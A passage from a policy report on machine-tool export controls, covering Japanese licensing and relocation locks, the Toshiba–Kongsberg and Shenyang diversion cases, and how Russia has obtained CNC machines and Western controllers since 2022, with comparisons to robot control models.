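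The exceptions are broad:

- Software for operating a machine that Category 2 does not list is exempt. So is the minimum software shipped with such a machine to make it run.
- Software for certain optical finishing machines falls under other entries.
- Software already in the public domain is exempt, as under export law generally.

The nuclear list has a matching entry. Its controls on machine-tool software exclude part programming software, which converts a design into cutting instructions but can't drive the machine directly.

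In the early 1990s, Western control lists included numerical control units as hardware, along with the circuit boards inside them that direct the motors. The machine-tool entries no longer list either. For controllers, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's machine-tool entry refers readers to its software entry, which covers software that turns "any combination of electronic devices" into a controller.

The likely reason is that controllers came to resemble ordinary computers. A maker can sell the same electronics in four-axis and five-axis versions and use software to set the number of axes. A control on the electronics would have covered many harmless industrial computers, while a customer with an uncontrolled unit could have added the fifth axis later with a software update. Because the control applies to the software, that update needs a licence.

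Controllers may also be harder to replace than the machines they run. According to 蕃新聞's *日本嚴控五軸機床軟硬體出口 衝擊大陸航空、半導體、軍工等精密製造* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, China makes 59.5% of its five-axis machines but only 30% to 38.7% of its advanced controllers. The article names Fanuc and Mitsubishi of Japan and Siemens of Germany as the suppliers of most of the remaining controllers. It gives no source for the percentages, and its main claim about Japanese law is doubtful, as explained below.

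Parts of this wording come close to describing a robot control model. The nuclear list defines contouring control as coordinated motions that follow instructions giving the next position and the speed for reaching it. A VLA also outputs the next positions, and a robot arm usually has six or seven joints that move together. But the exception for unlisted machines would exempt software for nearly every robot, because Category 2 lists only robots designed for unusual work, such as handling explosives or operating under heavy radiation.

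How governments drafted the entry is a more useful precedent than its exact scope. They defined software by what it enables a device to do, with a threshold that an engineer can count, and without describing the code. Counting coordinated axes works for machine tools because it gives a good idea of which shapes a machine can cut, whereas counting a robot's joints reveals very little about which jobs it can do.

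### From application to later inspection

Suppose the maker of the turbine-blade machine is Japanese, and the buyer repairs jet engines in a country that does not follow the nuclear guidelines. The maker has classified the machine and knows the export needs a licence, so it applies to METI before shipping.

The buyer has to supply an end-user statement that sets out what the machine is for and where it will stand. The buyer also has to give a written assurance that nobody will use the machine, or a copy of it, for nuclear explosives or in nuclear plants outside international inspection. Because the buyer's country is outside the guidelines, Japan should also obtain a promise that the buyer will ask for consent before passing the machine to a third country.

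Under the guidelines, officials then consider whether the machine suits the stated use and whether that use suits the buyer. A jet-engine repair shop has an obvious need for a machine with five axes and sub-micrometre repeatability, while a maker of garden furniture does not. Officials also look at whether the buyer has used secret purchasing channels or diverted earlier deliveries, and at how well the buyer's government controls exports.

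The US Commerce Department handled about 30,500 licence applications of all kinds in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to a summary of its annual report in 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a trade office in Shenzhen. The legal benchmark is 90 days.

Once the licence is granted, the maker takes the machine to the port, where Japanese customs officers check the licence. For uncontrolled machines, they ask for papers showing that no licence is needed. The licence also covers the minimum software needed to install, run and maintain the machine, but not its source code. The maker can later send fixes for faults, provided they don't improve the machine's performance.

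Checks after delivery are the weakest part of the procedure. American officials stationed abroad sometimes visit a buyer to see whether the goods are at the location given in the licence. Japan also inspects its own exporters. About 1,200 companies have registered internal compliance programmes with METI, which now chooses firms to visit based partly on how sensitive their technology is and how much their ownership or trade has changed.

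A visitor can easily confirm that a machine weighing several tonnes is still in the right building. Finding out what it cut last month is much harder, because the same machine can switch from civilian blades to missile parts within a day. The procedure therefore protects better against resale of the machine than against misuse by its approved owner.

With open weights, there would be neither an application to assess nor a machine to visit.

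### Relocation detection

Relocation detection replaces some of these visits. In the usual design, a motion sensor with its own power supply detects when someone lifts or moves the machine, even if the machine is unplugged. The controller then will not run programs until the owner contacts the maker and the maker supplies a code or sends an engineer. Before doing either, the maker can ask where the machine is and why it was moved.

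The device works only if the maker cooperates and the owner can't bypass it. It also does nothing about misuse at the approved address.

The nuclear guidelines do not require relocation detection devices, but Japan encourages them through its licensing system. In 2025, METI made machine tools with these devices eligible for a special bulk licence for export to certain countries. This licence lets a company make many shipments without applying for each one. The change covers machines on the nuclear part of Japan's list, so the ministry evidently trusts the device enough to give up some case-by-case review.

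There is little public evidence of how well it works. Neither METI nor the makers seem to have published figures on how often the devices lock a machine, how often the move that triggered the lock was a diversion, or how often someone defeats the lock. The best-known evidence is an anecdote from Liu Ge, a Chinese financial commentator cited by 蕃新聞, who said that factories in China had found their Japanese machines locked after merely moving them or changing a setting, and had to pay a high fee to unlock them.

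If Liu is right, the locks trigger in practice, at least for owners who aren't trying to avoid them. He says the makers lock the machines remotely, but a factory would have trouble telling this from a lock triggered by a sensor inside the machine. His account leaves open whether a determined smuggler with a good engineer could get round the lock, but it does show that locks can inconvenience honest owners who move machines around the shop floor.

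A developer that keeps a robot control model on its own servers has similar power over its customers, but open weights have no equivalent of the lock.

### Japan's rules in 2026

The available Japanese evidence indicates that no strict new export rules for five-axis machine tools took effect, although Chinese-language outlets reported in August 2026 that Japan had introduced them.

According to 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a revised Japanese order came into force on 16 August. It supposedly ended bulk licences for high-end five-axis machines, for parts such as rotary tables and spindles, and for services such as maintenance and software updates. Approval would take 45 to 180 days instead of about 15. 蕃新聞 gave a similar account and added that Japan might refuse more than 80% of applications from sectors such as aerospace, arms and semiconductors. Neither report gives the order's number.

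*Japan Export Trade Control Order Amendments (October 2026)* (Hamamoto, 2026) compares successive versions of the order in Japan's official law database and finds that the list of goods needing a security licence last changed on 14 February 2026. A METI notice that took effect on 16 August comes under a separate ordinance and did not amend the order. It requires companies to report to the ministry before they transfer certain technologies abroad. Its additions include permanent magnets, perovskite solar cells and materials for making semiconductors.

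Hamamoto works for TIMEWELL, which sells export-compliance software, and he has corrected errors in earlier versions of his article. But anyone can repeat his comparison, and the ministry's own papers support it for the February change. METI's *外為法関連の制度改正について* (2025) lists three new items, none of them a machine tool: machines for making peptides, certain metal powders, and modules with reprogrammable chips.

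On 9 October 2025, after Japanese machines turned up in Russian weapons production, Japan widened its end-use controls on unlisted goods that could help to make conventional weapons. METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2025) names the goods by customs heading, including lathes, mills and machining centres of any precision. Exporters of general-purpose machine tools now have to check for possible military use, as Hsiao reported in *Japan to expand export controls on dual-use technologies from October 9*.

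The same reform is partly aimed at diversion through friendly countries, according to METI's *外為令等（補完的輸出規制等）の改正の概要について* (2025). Hamamoto explains that an exporter now needs a licence even for a destination with strict controls of its own if the ministry notifies the exporter that the shipment is a concern.

This reform affects machines like the job-shop mill from the earlier example. The mill's 9 µm accuracy still keeps it off the list, but a Japanese exporter now has to ask what the buyer will make with it. Further changes to the machine-tool limits do not seem imminent. According to TIMEWELL, the draft that METI opened for comment in October 2026 would amend items 3-2, 5, 7 and 12 of the Japanese list, while machine tools are in items 2 and 6.

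## How machine tools reached forbidden buyers before 2022

In the best-documented breach of machine-tool controls, the Toshiba–Kongsberg case, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union milling machines for ship propellers. The sale became a scandal in 1987 because American officials believed the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to hear.

### The Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

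John Walker, an American naval officer, ran a spy ring that told the Soviet Union how well the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. According to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989), Soviet officials then began looking in the West for machines that could make quieter propellers.

In late 1979 or early 1980, the Soviet foreign trade agency Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako found a willing supplier, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba. Japanese export officials were already watching Wako because it traded with Vietnam, so a much larger trading house, C. Itoh, took over the deal, as Wicken explains in *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm* (1988).

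The Soviet side wanted four milling machines that could each move nine axes at once. Each weighed 100 to 120 tonnes and could cut a propeller up to 11 metres across. CoCom's rules allowed its members to sell controllers to the Soviet bloc only if the controllers moved no more than two axes at once, or three with special permission.

The buyers also insisted that the controllers come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms company that had recently equipped a large Soviet factory. Kongsberg's computer division had lost money for years and was close to being shut down. Its sales manager later said it would not have won the order if it had kept to the rules. Kongsberg signed a contract for about $2 million in April 1981, and Toshiba Machine's share was about $17 million.

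Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg both lied to get their licences. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis machine to help improve the electricity supply in Leningrad. The model it named did not appear in its sales brochures, but no official asked why. Kongsberg told the Norwegian trade ministry that its controllers were the simple two-axis version it made for the Soviet bloc. Customs officers in both countries relied on the companies' papers because they could not check the equipment.

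Kongsberg sent the controllers to Japan, and Toshiba Machine shipped them with the mills directly to the Soviet Union. Over 18 months, Japanese and Norwegian engineers made six trips to install the equipment at the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Toshiba Machine delivered four more propeller mills in 1984, each with five axes, which it had declared as drilling machines.

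The ban does not seem to have raised the machines' price. The Soviet Union paid about 4.35 million dollars for each nine-axis mill, and Wrubel values that type of mill at 4 to 5 million.

Hitori Kumagai, who had been Wako's representative in Moscow, described the sale in a letter to CoCom in December 1985, after leaving the company. Licensing and customs officials had not discovered it. Accounts of his motives differ. Wicken repeats an allegation that he had first asked Toshiba to pay for his silence, while in another version he resigned because Wako would not promote him. King's College London also mentions a rival account of the discovery, in which the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change back to the sale.

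The Japanese government did little about the letter for more than a year. It opened a full investigation only after the US defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, contacted his Japanese counterpart directly. Norwegian police began investigating in March 1987 and confirmed the American account within weeks.

### Penalties and new laws

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, a penalty that King's College London values at more than 100 million dollars. It also barred C. Itoh from selling machine tools there for three months. The criminal penalties were much lighter. A Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about 16,000 dollars, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences. The chairman and president of Toshiba Machine's parent company resigned, although Wrubel found no evidence that they had known about the sale.

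Norwegian prosecutors charged the sales manager with giving the ministry false information, because breaking CoCom's rules was not in itself a crime in Norway. The government closed Kongsberg's trading company.

American politicians wanted harsher punishment, and some smashed Toshiba radios with sledgehammers outside the Capitol. The Senate voted to ban imports from both groups for two to five years. Large American companies lobbied against the ban because many depended on Toshiba parts, and Congress settled on milder sanctions in 1988.

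Japan also changed its law in 1987. According to the US National Academies, the trade ministry's stated power had been to limit exports for economic reasons, and the amendments let it do so for international security as well. The maximum prison sentence rose from three years to five, and the ministry planned to increase its export inspectors from 34 to 80. Norway, which had only six licensing officials, proposed extending the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten and controlling services and technology as well as goods.

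### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

The claim has a sound technical basis, because accurately cut propeller blades make less noise. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments* (1987) points out that a navy can fit a better propeller to an existing submarine, whereas most other ways of quieting one require a new design.

Pentagon officials estimated that the sale had saved the Soviet Union seven to ten years of propeller development and that the US would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. Other estimates of the damage ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. In Congress, supporters of sanctions said the machines had cut Soviet submarine noise to one-twentieth of its previous level. They also cited a Soviet submarine that was much quieter when it next put to sea than when American crews had followed it into port.

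However, Soviet submarines had been getting quieter since the second half of the 1960s. Norway's defence research institute, FFI, estimated that many small changes had halved the noise every three years. At that rate a twentyfold reduction takes about 13 years, so the Soviet navy could have achieved it by the early 1980s without any help from Toshiba.

The first two nine-axis mills were in place by December 1983. According to National Security Journal's *Russia’s Victor III-Class Submarine Had Just 1 Mission*, the Victor III class had entered service four years earlier with several quieting features, including an unusual double propeller. The National Interest's *Russia's Victor III* recounts that some naval officers called these boats "Walker submarines" because they thought the Walker spy ring was responsible.

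The nine-axis mills may not have been used for submarines. Wrubel reports that American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union used them for aircraft carriers and used only the five-axis mills for submarines. The five-axis mills were not all running until late 1984, so they had little time to change the fleet before the scandal broke. The Baltic shipyard had also received Kongsberg controllers for five-axis French machines in the mid-1970s, and shipyards used most of that batch to mill propellers, propeller models and turbine blades.

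Soviet researchers had published important work on quiet propellers between 1969 and 1974. Norwegian and American experts seem to have agreed that Soviet workers could already finish good propellers by hand, although slowly. The mills therefore probably helped mainly with production. The Soviet navy had about 300 submarines to equip, and with the mills it could replace noisy propellers much faster.

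Neither side was neutral. The Pentagon office that publicised the affair was fighting a proposal in Congress to loosen export controls, and FFI had worked closely with Kongsberg since the late 1950s. The noise measurements that could settle the question were secret. On the public evidence, the machines probably sped up an improvement already well under way, and the twentyfold figure is not a credible measure of their effect.

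Even so, the sale was more useful to the Soviet Union than most smuggled technology. The U.S. Naval Institute noted that one or two such mills could make enough propellers to matter, so Soviet engineers did not have to copy them. But the sale supplied only eight mills, whereas anyone who obtained the weights of a robot control model could make as many copies as they liked.

### Shenyang's machines and their European controllers

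Kongsberg and Toshiba sold directly to a forbidden buyer. In a more recent case, a European company legally sold controllers to a Chinese manufacturer, and the controllers ended up in North Korea.

Shenyang Machine Tool, one of China's largest machine tool makers, bought control units and software licences for six-axis machines from a European supplier, on condition that it did not re-export them to North Korea or other sanctioned states. Albright and Faragasso (2025) report in *New Information on Shenyang Machine Tool Company's Illicit Sales to North Korea* that a European government later obtained evidence that at least two machines with this software had gone to North Korea in 2015. The evidence indicated that some company officials knew who the customer was. Shenyang had hosted a North Korean delegation in 2013 and employed someone whose sales territory included the country.

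The European government wanted to prosecute, but China refused to cooperate. The Europeans also withheld some evidence because they did not trust Chinese investigators with it.

China's own inquiry found that three machines, one more than the Europeans had known of, had passed through several buyers to Dandong, a city on the North Korean border. China identified the final user as a small tulip trader who had paid in cash, and declared the sale legal. Albright and Faragasso note that the tulip shop had no storage space and no need for a six-axis mill. The investigators did not try to find the machines.

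No one was prosecuted, and neither the European Union nor the US imposed sanctions over the case. Albright and Faragasso do not name the European country or the supplier, so outsiders cannot check the evidence about what Shenyang's staff knew. But the account of the route to Dandong comes from China's own inquiry, and China had no reason to invent it.

Shenyang later sold openly to Russia. Albright and Faragasso found six shipments between September 2022 and February 2024, worth a total of $415,355. All six were in customs categories that the US considers a high priority to keep out of Russia. But the shipments averaged only about $69,000 each, so the machines were probably fairly ordinary, and there is no evidence that they contained the European software. A separate trading company sent another five shipments of Shenyang machines and parts, worth $320,619.

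### Why a built-in controller is hard to follow

A controller maker often sells to a machine builder before the builder has found a customer for the finished machine, so the licensing officer can check the builder but not the final user. The builder then installs the controller in a machine sold under its own brand, and the export papers describe the whole machine. If the machine leaves from a third country, customs officers there apply that country's rules. The government that licensed the controller may still have a legal right to forbid re-export, but its police cannot search factories abroad, such as one in Shenyang.

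Kongsberg's controllers had reached forbidden buyers in the same way decades earlier. Norwegian police found that more than a hundred had gone to the Soviet Union, China or Eastern Europe inside machines built in other Western countries, in breach of CoCom's rules.

CoCom had a procedure to prevent this. The importing country was supposed to issue a certificate confirming the sale and accepting responsibility for controlling the product. Norwegian officials did not think component suppliers needed one. CoCom told them otherwise in 1976, but they still did not demand certificates for controllers that Kongsberg sold to its French partner. Each government could therefore assume that the other was checking the final buyer.

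A developer that licenses a closed robot control model to robot makers would face a similar problem. The weights could be stored on the onboard computer of a robot sold under another company's name, and the developer might never learn who bought the robot. A regular online check could help, but only if the robot stopped working when the check failed.

### A centrifuge workshop in Malaysia

A buyer can also avoid importing machine tools by having the parts made elsewhere. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, ran a network that sold nuclear technology to Libya and Iran. In 2001, the Malaysian company Scomi Precision Engineering opened a workshop and took an order from a customer in Dubai. The workshop made centrifuge parts meant for Libya's secret programme. Centrifuges are fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

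Scomi said that B.S.A. Tahir, an associate of Khan, had misled it into thinking the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Tahir said that senior people at the company knew where the parts were going. In 2006, Japanese police arrested five executives of Mitutoyo, a maker of precision measuring instruments, over equipment it had sold to Scomi.

An exporter that checked the buyer would have found a real engineering company with a factory. The machine tools never had to leave the workshop, so an inspector would have had to recognise the parts. Few people outside the nuclear industry could have told a centrifuge component from oil equipment.

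### How buyers got round the controls

These cases involve six mechanisms, and most cases combine several:

| Mechanism | How it works | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| False description | The seller declares a less capable machine than the one it ships | Toshiba Machine's nine-axis mills, declared as two-axis machines |
| Collusion inside the supplier | Staff knowingly help a forbidden buyer | Kongsberg and Toshiba Machine; probably Shenyang |
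| Re-export | A permitted buyer passes the item on | The European controllers that Shenyang bought |
| Controlled parts inside other goods | A listed component travels in a machine that its maker's government does not license | Kongsberg controllers in other companies' machines; Shenyang |
| Unwilling government | The state with the power to investigate does little | China over Shenyang; Japan in 1986 |
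| Production elsewhere | The buyer imports finished parts instead of machine tools | The Malaysian centrifuge workshop |

False descriptions are the easiest to catch. An engineer at the port could have seen that Toshiba Machine's two-storey mills had more than two axes. Collusion is harder to deal with because most licensing systems depend on exporters to classify their own goods and report suspicious buyers. Norwegian officials especially trusted Kongsberg because it was a large, state-owned arms company. An unwilling government is the most serious obstacle because the supplier's country can't force another state to open its files by improving its own inspections or paperwork.

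Collusion would be the greatest danger for robot control models with closed weights. Many people had a chance to notice the Leningrad sale because it required ships, heavy lifting equipment and repeated visits by engineers, but a single employee could copy a model onto a memory stick.

### Refusals, seizures and worse machines

Kongsberg's record contains some of the best evidence that the controls worked. Norwegian police examined 141 controllers that the company had sold to the Soviet Union between 1974 and 1987, and found that 112 broke CoCom's rules. But Wicken's breakdown of the sales indicates that the controls were more effective than this count suggests.

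Kongsberg sold 32 of the controllers in the mid-1970s, before CoCom's members had agreed whether the rules covered them. From 1977, it made a simpler controller, the NC2000, for the Soviet bloc because the rules kept it from selling its main product there. The police looked at 91 ordinary sales of the NC2000. Of these controllers, 29 could move two axes at once, 55 could move three, and seven could move four. Western governments usually approved three-axis controllers if the seller applied, so in most of these cases Kongsberg broke the rules by not applying.

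Wicken counts only 17 controllers, including the four for Toshiba's nine-axis mills, that clearly gave Soviet industry more than the export rules were meant to allow. For most of its orders after 1976, the Soviet Union got a worse product than Kongsberg's Western customers could buy. The rules failed to stop the propeller mills, but they limited the general quality of what Kongsberg sold to the Soviet Union.

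Refusing a licence did not always keep the technology from the buyer. In 1976, the US government refused to let Cyril Bath, an American manufacturer, sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses that could have helped its aircraft industry. The government changed its mind when it learned that France had already supplied the Soviet Union with similar presses. CoCom still blocked the American sale because France would not admit to supplying its presses.

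Seizures are clearer successes. During the 1980s, US customs officers ran Operation Exodus, which targeted high-risk goods and their exporters, and seized illegal shipments at the border. In October 2003, after the controls on the equipment had failed, German and Italian authorities diverted the cargo ship *BBC China* and seized the centrifuge parts it was carrying from the Malaysian workshop to Libya. Libya announced that December that it would give up its nuclear weapons programme, although it had also been negotiating with Britain and the US for months.

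The Shenyang case also stopped exports of the controlled software to China, at least temporarily, because the Chinese government would not investigate the dishonest customer. This may have prevented further diversion, but honest Chinese customers lost access too.

Successes like these leave fewer records than failures, which can lead to police files, trials and parliamentary hearings. A refusal usually produces a confidential letter, and CoCom kept even its procedures secret. If a buyer gives up before applying, there may be no record. Engineers in a weapons programme know when they had to use a worse machine, but their government has strong reasons to hide it.

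Officials publicise seizures, but the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many shipments got through. A rise could mean better enforcement or more smuggling.

Many failures also go unrecorded. Kongsberg had been selling controllers to the Soviet Union for more than a decade before the police went through its files, which they did only because of the Toshiba sale.

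## What the controls have cost Russia since 2022

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition that includes the US, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan has tried to cut off Russia's entire arms industry from imported machine tools. By comparison, Toshiba Machine delivered eight machines to Leningrad, and the Shenyang case involved three. The post-2022 effort is unusually well documented because outsiders could obtain detailed Russian customs records until 2023, and company documents have leaked since.

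### Dependence before the invasion

Russia's machine tool industry nearly collapsed in the 1990s. *War Machine* (2024), a study by the Washington research group C4ADS, puts imports at up to 90% of Russia's machine tools in the mid-2010s. With government support, Russian output of CNC lathes and machining centres rose from 147 in 2013 to 1,022 in 2021. That was still small compared with the more than 15,000 CNC machines Russia imported between January 2021 and July 2023, according to an investigation summarised by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

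Russia depended even more on foreign parts, buying up to 95% of original components abroad, according to figures from the Economic Security Council of Ukraine (ESCU), a think tank, cited in Litnarovych's *Russia Acquires a Whopping $18.2 Billion in CNC Machines Despite Sanctions*. Most of the machines and components came from countries that later joined the coalition. So in early 2022, the premise that there were few suppliers and their governments would cooperate seemed to hold well for Russia.

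### A slow start

Coalition members tightened their export controls at different times. C4ADS records that Japan began requiring licences for CNC machine tools bound for Russia on 18 March 2022, Taiwan tightened its rules in January 2023, and South Korea did so on 28 April 2023. EU rules went far beyond the Wassenaar precision limits and covered most, if not all, CNC machines. But ESCU complained, in a report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Third-best option* (2024), that the coalition paid little attention to machine tools in the first year.

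The coalition also keeps a shared list of "common high-priority items", the goods it most wants to keep out of Russia. In January 2024, this list had 45 customs codes, mainly for electronics. In February, two years after the invasion, the coalition added a group for CNC machine tools and their parts, which brought the total to 50. Later that year, the US extended its Russia controls to some machine-tool software, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported.

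More recent measures target the routes into Russia. In April 2026, the EU used its anti-circumvention tool for the first time, banning exports of CNC machining centres to Kyrgyzstan because of the high risk that traders would send them on to Russia (Interfax, *EU activates anti-circumvention tool for first time, bans exports of some machines*, 2026). In July, Ukraine sanctioned 30 companies and 42 people who supply CNC machines to Russia, BlackSeaNews reported.

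### Import volumes

Russia bought more machine tools after the invasion than before it. *Ore to Ordnance* (Borovikov et al., 2024), a report for the British defence institute RUSI and the Open Source Centre, uses commercial trade data to trace the supply of Russian artillery. In its data, monthly imports of machine tools and their control systems rose from $29 million in January 2022 to $121 million in July 2023, and China's share of machine tool imports rose from 12% before the invasion to 57%. The Odessa Journal also reports a rise in China's share, but from 20% before the invasion to 71% in 2024.

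Some published totals are misleading. The $18.2 billion in Litnarovych's headline covers January 2023 to July 2024 and includes components and consumables such as cutting tools. Machine tools accounted for a little over $4 billion of that.

Researchers at the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, track all the high-priority goods. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that the total value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period. CNC machines and components were the only group whose imports rose.

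The overall fall may be smaller than this suggests. Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, used records of individual Russian imports and found that imports of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023 were only 10% below their level before the controls. The 2026 study used what other countries report selling to Russia, because complete Russian records are no longer available. In the tracker's first edition, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) acknowledge that this method undercounts the trade. The Emirates, for example, publish no product-level figures. For machine tools, undercounting would mean that imports rose even more than the tracker found.

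### Routes through Turkey, the Emirates and China

Between January 2023 and March 2024, at least 2,113 companies supplied Russia with machine tools made in Western or allied countries. Borovikov and colleagues counted 508 suppliers in Turkey and 340 in China. Many of these suppliers were new. Two Chinese firms founded in April and August 2022 sold Russia $75 million worth of American and Taiwanese machines in those 15 months.

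C4ADS traced individual importers through customs, procurement and leaked tax records. One of them, the Moscow distributor AMG, sells lathes made by the Japanese company Tsugami. Before Japan's controls, a Japanese trading company shipped 74% of AMG's Tsugami machines. By the end of 2023, more than 80% came from a reseller in Shenzhen and a company in the Emirates. The Emirati company directed some of the Shenzhen shipments without handling the machines.

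Tsugami's shipments to Russia through China grew roughly 150-fold between 2021 and 2024, according to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet. Some of the added shipments probably replaced machines that used to come directly from Japan.

Russia also gets machine tools from Western companies' factories in China. Of 30 leading Western machine tool brands, 22 have manufacturing subsidiaries there. Borovikov and colleagues traced three machines from an American company's plant in Jiaxing, through a distributor in Beijing, to a Russian importer. The importer had contracts to supply a company that made nuclear warhead components but also valves for gas pipelines.

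### Siemens and Fanuc controllers in Chinese machines

Siemens and Fanuc controllers reach Russia inside Chinese machines, much as European controllers reached North Korea inside machines made by Shenyang. Selling the controllers to a civilian Chinese manufacturer is legal, and China has no sanctions against Russia, so it does not stop the finished machines at its border.

Steblivskyi and Liemienov, in *Siemens and Fanuc Left Russia* (June 2026), traced this route through Promoil, a Russian distributor under US sanctions since 2023. Promoil sells machines under two brands, SOLEX and STANZA, that barely exist outside Russian-language websites. To mark its 25th anniversary, it published video interviews with customers, and the machines in the background matched models from Neway and Taikan of China and Akira Seiki of Taiwan. In some shots, a sheet of paper covered the original logo. Most of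 the machines had Fanuc controllers, and two had Siemens ones. Nearly all the machines in Promoil's February 2025 catalogue also had Fanuc or Siemens controllers.

Another supplier, Priminer, has a German company in Neumünster and a factory in China. The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026) reports that the newspaper *Die Zeit* obtained a list of Priminer's Russian customers. In December 2023, a subsidiary of the missile maker Almaz-Antey received a machine with a Siemens controller while under US and EU sanctions. The US sanctioned Priminer's Russian company two months later. In April 2024, an employee of Priminer's Russian dealer wrote that deliveries would continue under the name "Evolution", and 17 renamed machines went to a manufacturer of artillery guns.

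Priminer's German company denies breaking any rules and says it has no legal connection to the Russian one. Siemens says its Chinese partner signed end-user declarations, but that it "cannot always be ruled out" that goods reach Russia without Siemens's knowledge. Fanuc told StateWatch, the Ukrainian think tank behind the Promoil investigation, that it requires customers to promise in writing not to supply Russia. Fanuc would not discuss its dealings with Neway or Akira Seiki.

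These investigations prove that the controllers are in Russia, but they usually don't show when the makers sold them or who knew where they were going. At a Moscow trade fair in 2026, the Chinese company Ningbo Blin displayed a machine with a Fanuc controller, two years after the EU sanctioned the company. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can't Solve* (November 2026) acknowledges that the controller's age and route are unknown. Ningbo Blin could have bought the controller before the sanctions.

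Siemens and Fanuc still have more influence over this trade than most governments do, because so few companies make good controllers. Using that influence would be expensive, since thousands of Chinese machine builders are their customers. Russia is also trying to end its dependence on these controllers. Almaz-Antey is developing replacement modules for a common Siemens controller, and in May 2026 a factory in Ulyanovsk that once belonged to the German-Japanese group DMG Mori exhibited copies of Western machines with Russian controllers. Several of Promoil's customers said they liked Fanuc because their staff already knew it.

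### The Haas penalty

Governments have occasionally punished machine tool makers. In January 2025, the American company Haas Automation agreed to pay about $2.5 million to two US agencies. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Haas Automation to Pay Over $2.5 Million in Combined Civil Penalties* (2025), Haas admitted 41 unlicensed sales of spare parts through distributors, 32 to Chinese buyers and nine to Russian ones. All the buyers were on a US list of organisations that cannot be sold even ordinary goods without a licence.

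The parts were worth $29,254 in total, and the Bureau's share of the penalty was $1.5 million, about 51 times as much. A penalty that large gives other makers a good reason to check who buys their parts. But Haas made the nine Russian sales between January 2020 and November 2021, before the invasion. The case is therefore evidence of how strictly the US enforces its rules against a company on its own territory, and it is of little use for judging the wartime controls.

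Pressure on banks can work faster and reach further. Russia's imports from India of one group of high-priority goods, mostly electronics, fell from $137 million in August 2024 to $7 million in September, after a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks in July. Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop to the US threat to punish foreign banks that finance such trade. The US has not achieved anything similar with China, which supplies about three-quarters of the high-priority goods.

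### Denial and delay

Watling and Somerville of RUSI, in a paper on how to weaken Russian arms production, set the aim as "lags, shortages and loss of key capabilities". The controls have failed to deny Russia CNC machines in general, but they may have partly succeeded with new machines from the best makers. C4ADS examined 259 shipments of South Korean machines that a Hong Kong company sent to a Russian distributor between February 2022 and November 2023. It found used machines in 242 of them, including almost all of those sent from late October 2022. The company seems to have had trouble buying new machines, even though South Korea did not restrict these exports until April 2023.

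There is little evidence of delays. Russia's imports of high-priority goods collapsed in the spring of 2022 and began to recover late that year, so some factories probably waited months for equipment. In December 2023, a maker of air-defence launchers went to a Russian court to sue GUT, the Russian subsidiary of the German toolmaker Gühring, for breach of contract over delayed goods that were due by 5 June. C4ADS suggests that trouble with GUT's Turkish suppliers may have caused the delay, but this is doubtful because those suppliers were still delivering in August.

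### Price

The best evidence of a cost to Russia is in prices. Risinger and Hilgenstock calculate a premium for each type of product:

$$m=\frac{p_{\text{Russia}}}{p_{\text{others}}}-1$$

Here $p_{\text{Russia}}$ is the average price per item that Russia pays China, and $p_{\text{others}}$ is the average that China's other customers pay. For CNC machines and components, the premium was modest before the invasion and settled near 300% in 2025, so Russia paid about four times as much as other buyers.

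Some of this premium comes from the kind of machines Russia buys rather than from a markup. A single customs code covers both cheap and expensive machines, and Russian factories now buy from China the advanced models they used to buy from Germany or Japan. If China's other customers mostly buy simpler machines, Russia would show a high premium even if every buyer paid the same price for the same model. Risinger and Hilgenstock say a preference for better goods could explain the premium Russia already paid in 2021, but they make no claim about what caused the later rise.

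A Bank of Finland study compared price changes instead. Between 2021 and 2024, Chinese prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers and by 9% for other buyers, according to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025). Prices for Russian buyers therefore rose by about 72% relative to prices for other buyers ($1.87/1.09\approx1.72$). Comparing price changes removes the effect of any quality difference that already existed in 2021, but not the effect of Russia's switch to more advanced Chinese models.

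The same study shows why import values alone can be misleading. China's exports of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76% in value but fell by 13% in quantity, so the price per unit doubled (Fortune, 2025). But higher prices probably don't explain the whole increase in Russia's machine tool imports, whose monthly value roughly quadrupled between January 2022 and July 2023. Even if prices had risen by 87% over that period, Russia would have been importing more than twice as many machines.

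In one case, C4ADS compared prices for what may be the same machine at different points on its route to Russia. In June 2023, a Turkish company bought a five-axis machine made by the German firm Hermle for €124,500, or about $135,000. A week later, a related company exported what appears to be the same machine for about $155,000, with Kazakhstan as the stated destination. A Moscow company then imported a Hermle machine of similar weight at a declared value of $673,000, about five times the original price. Traders can misstate these values, so the real markup may have been different.

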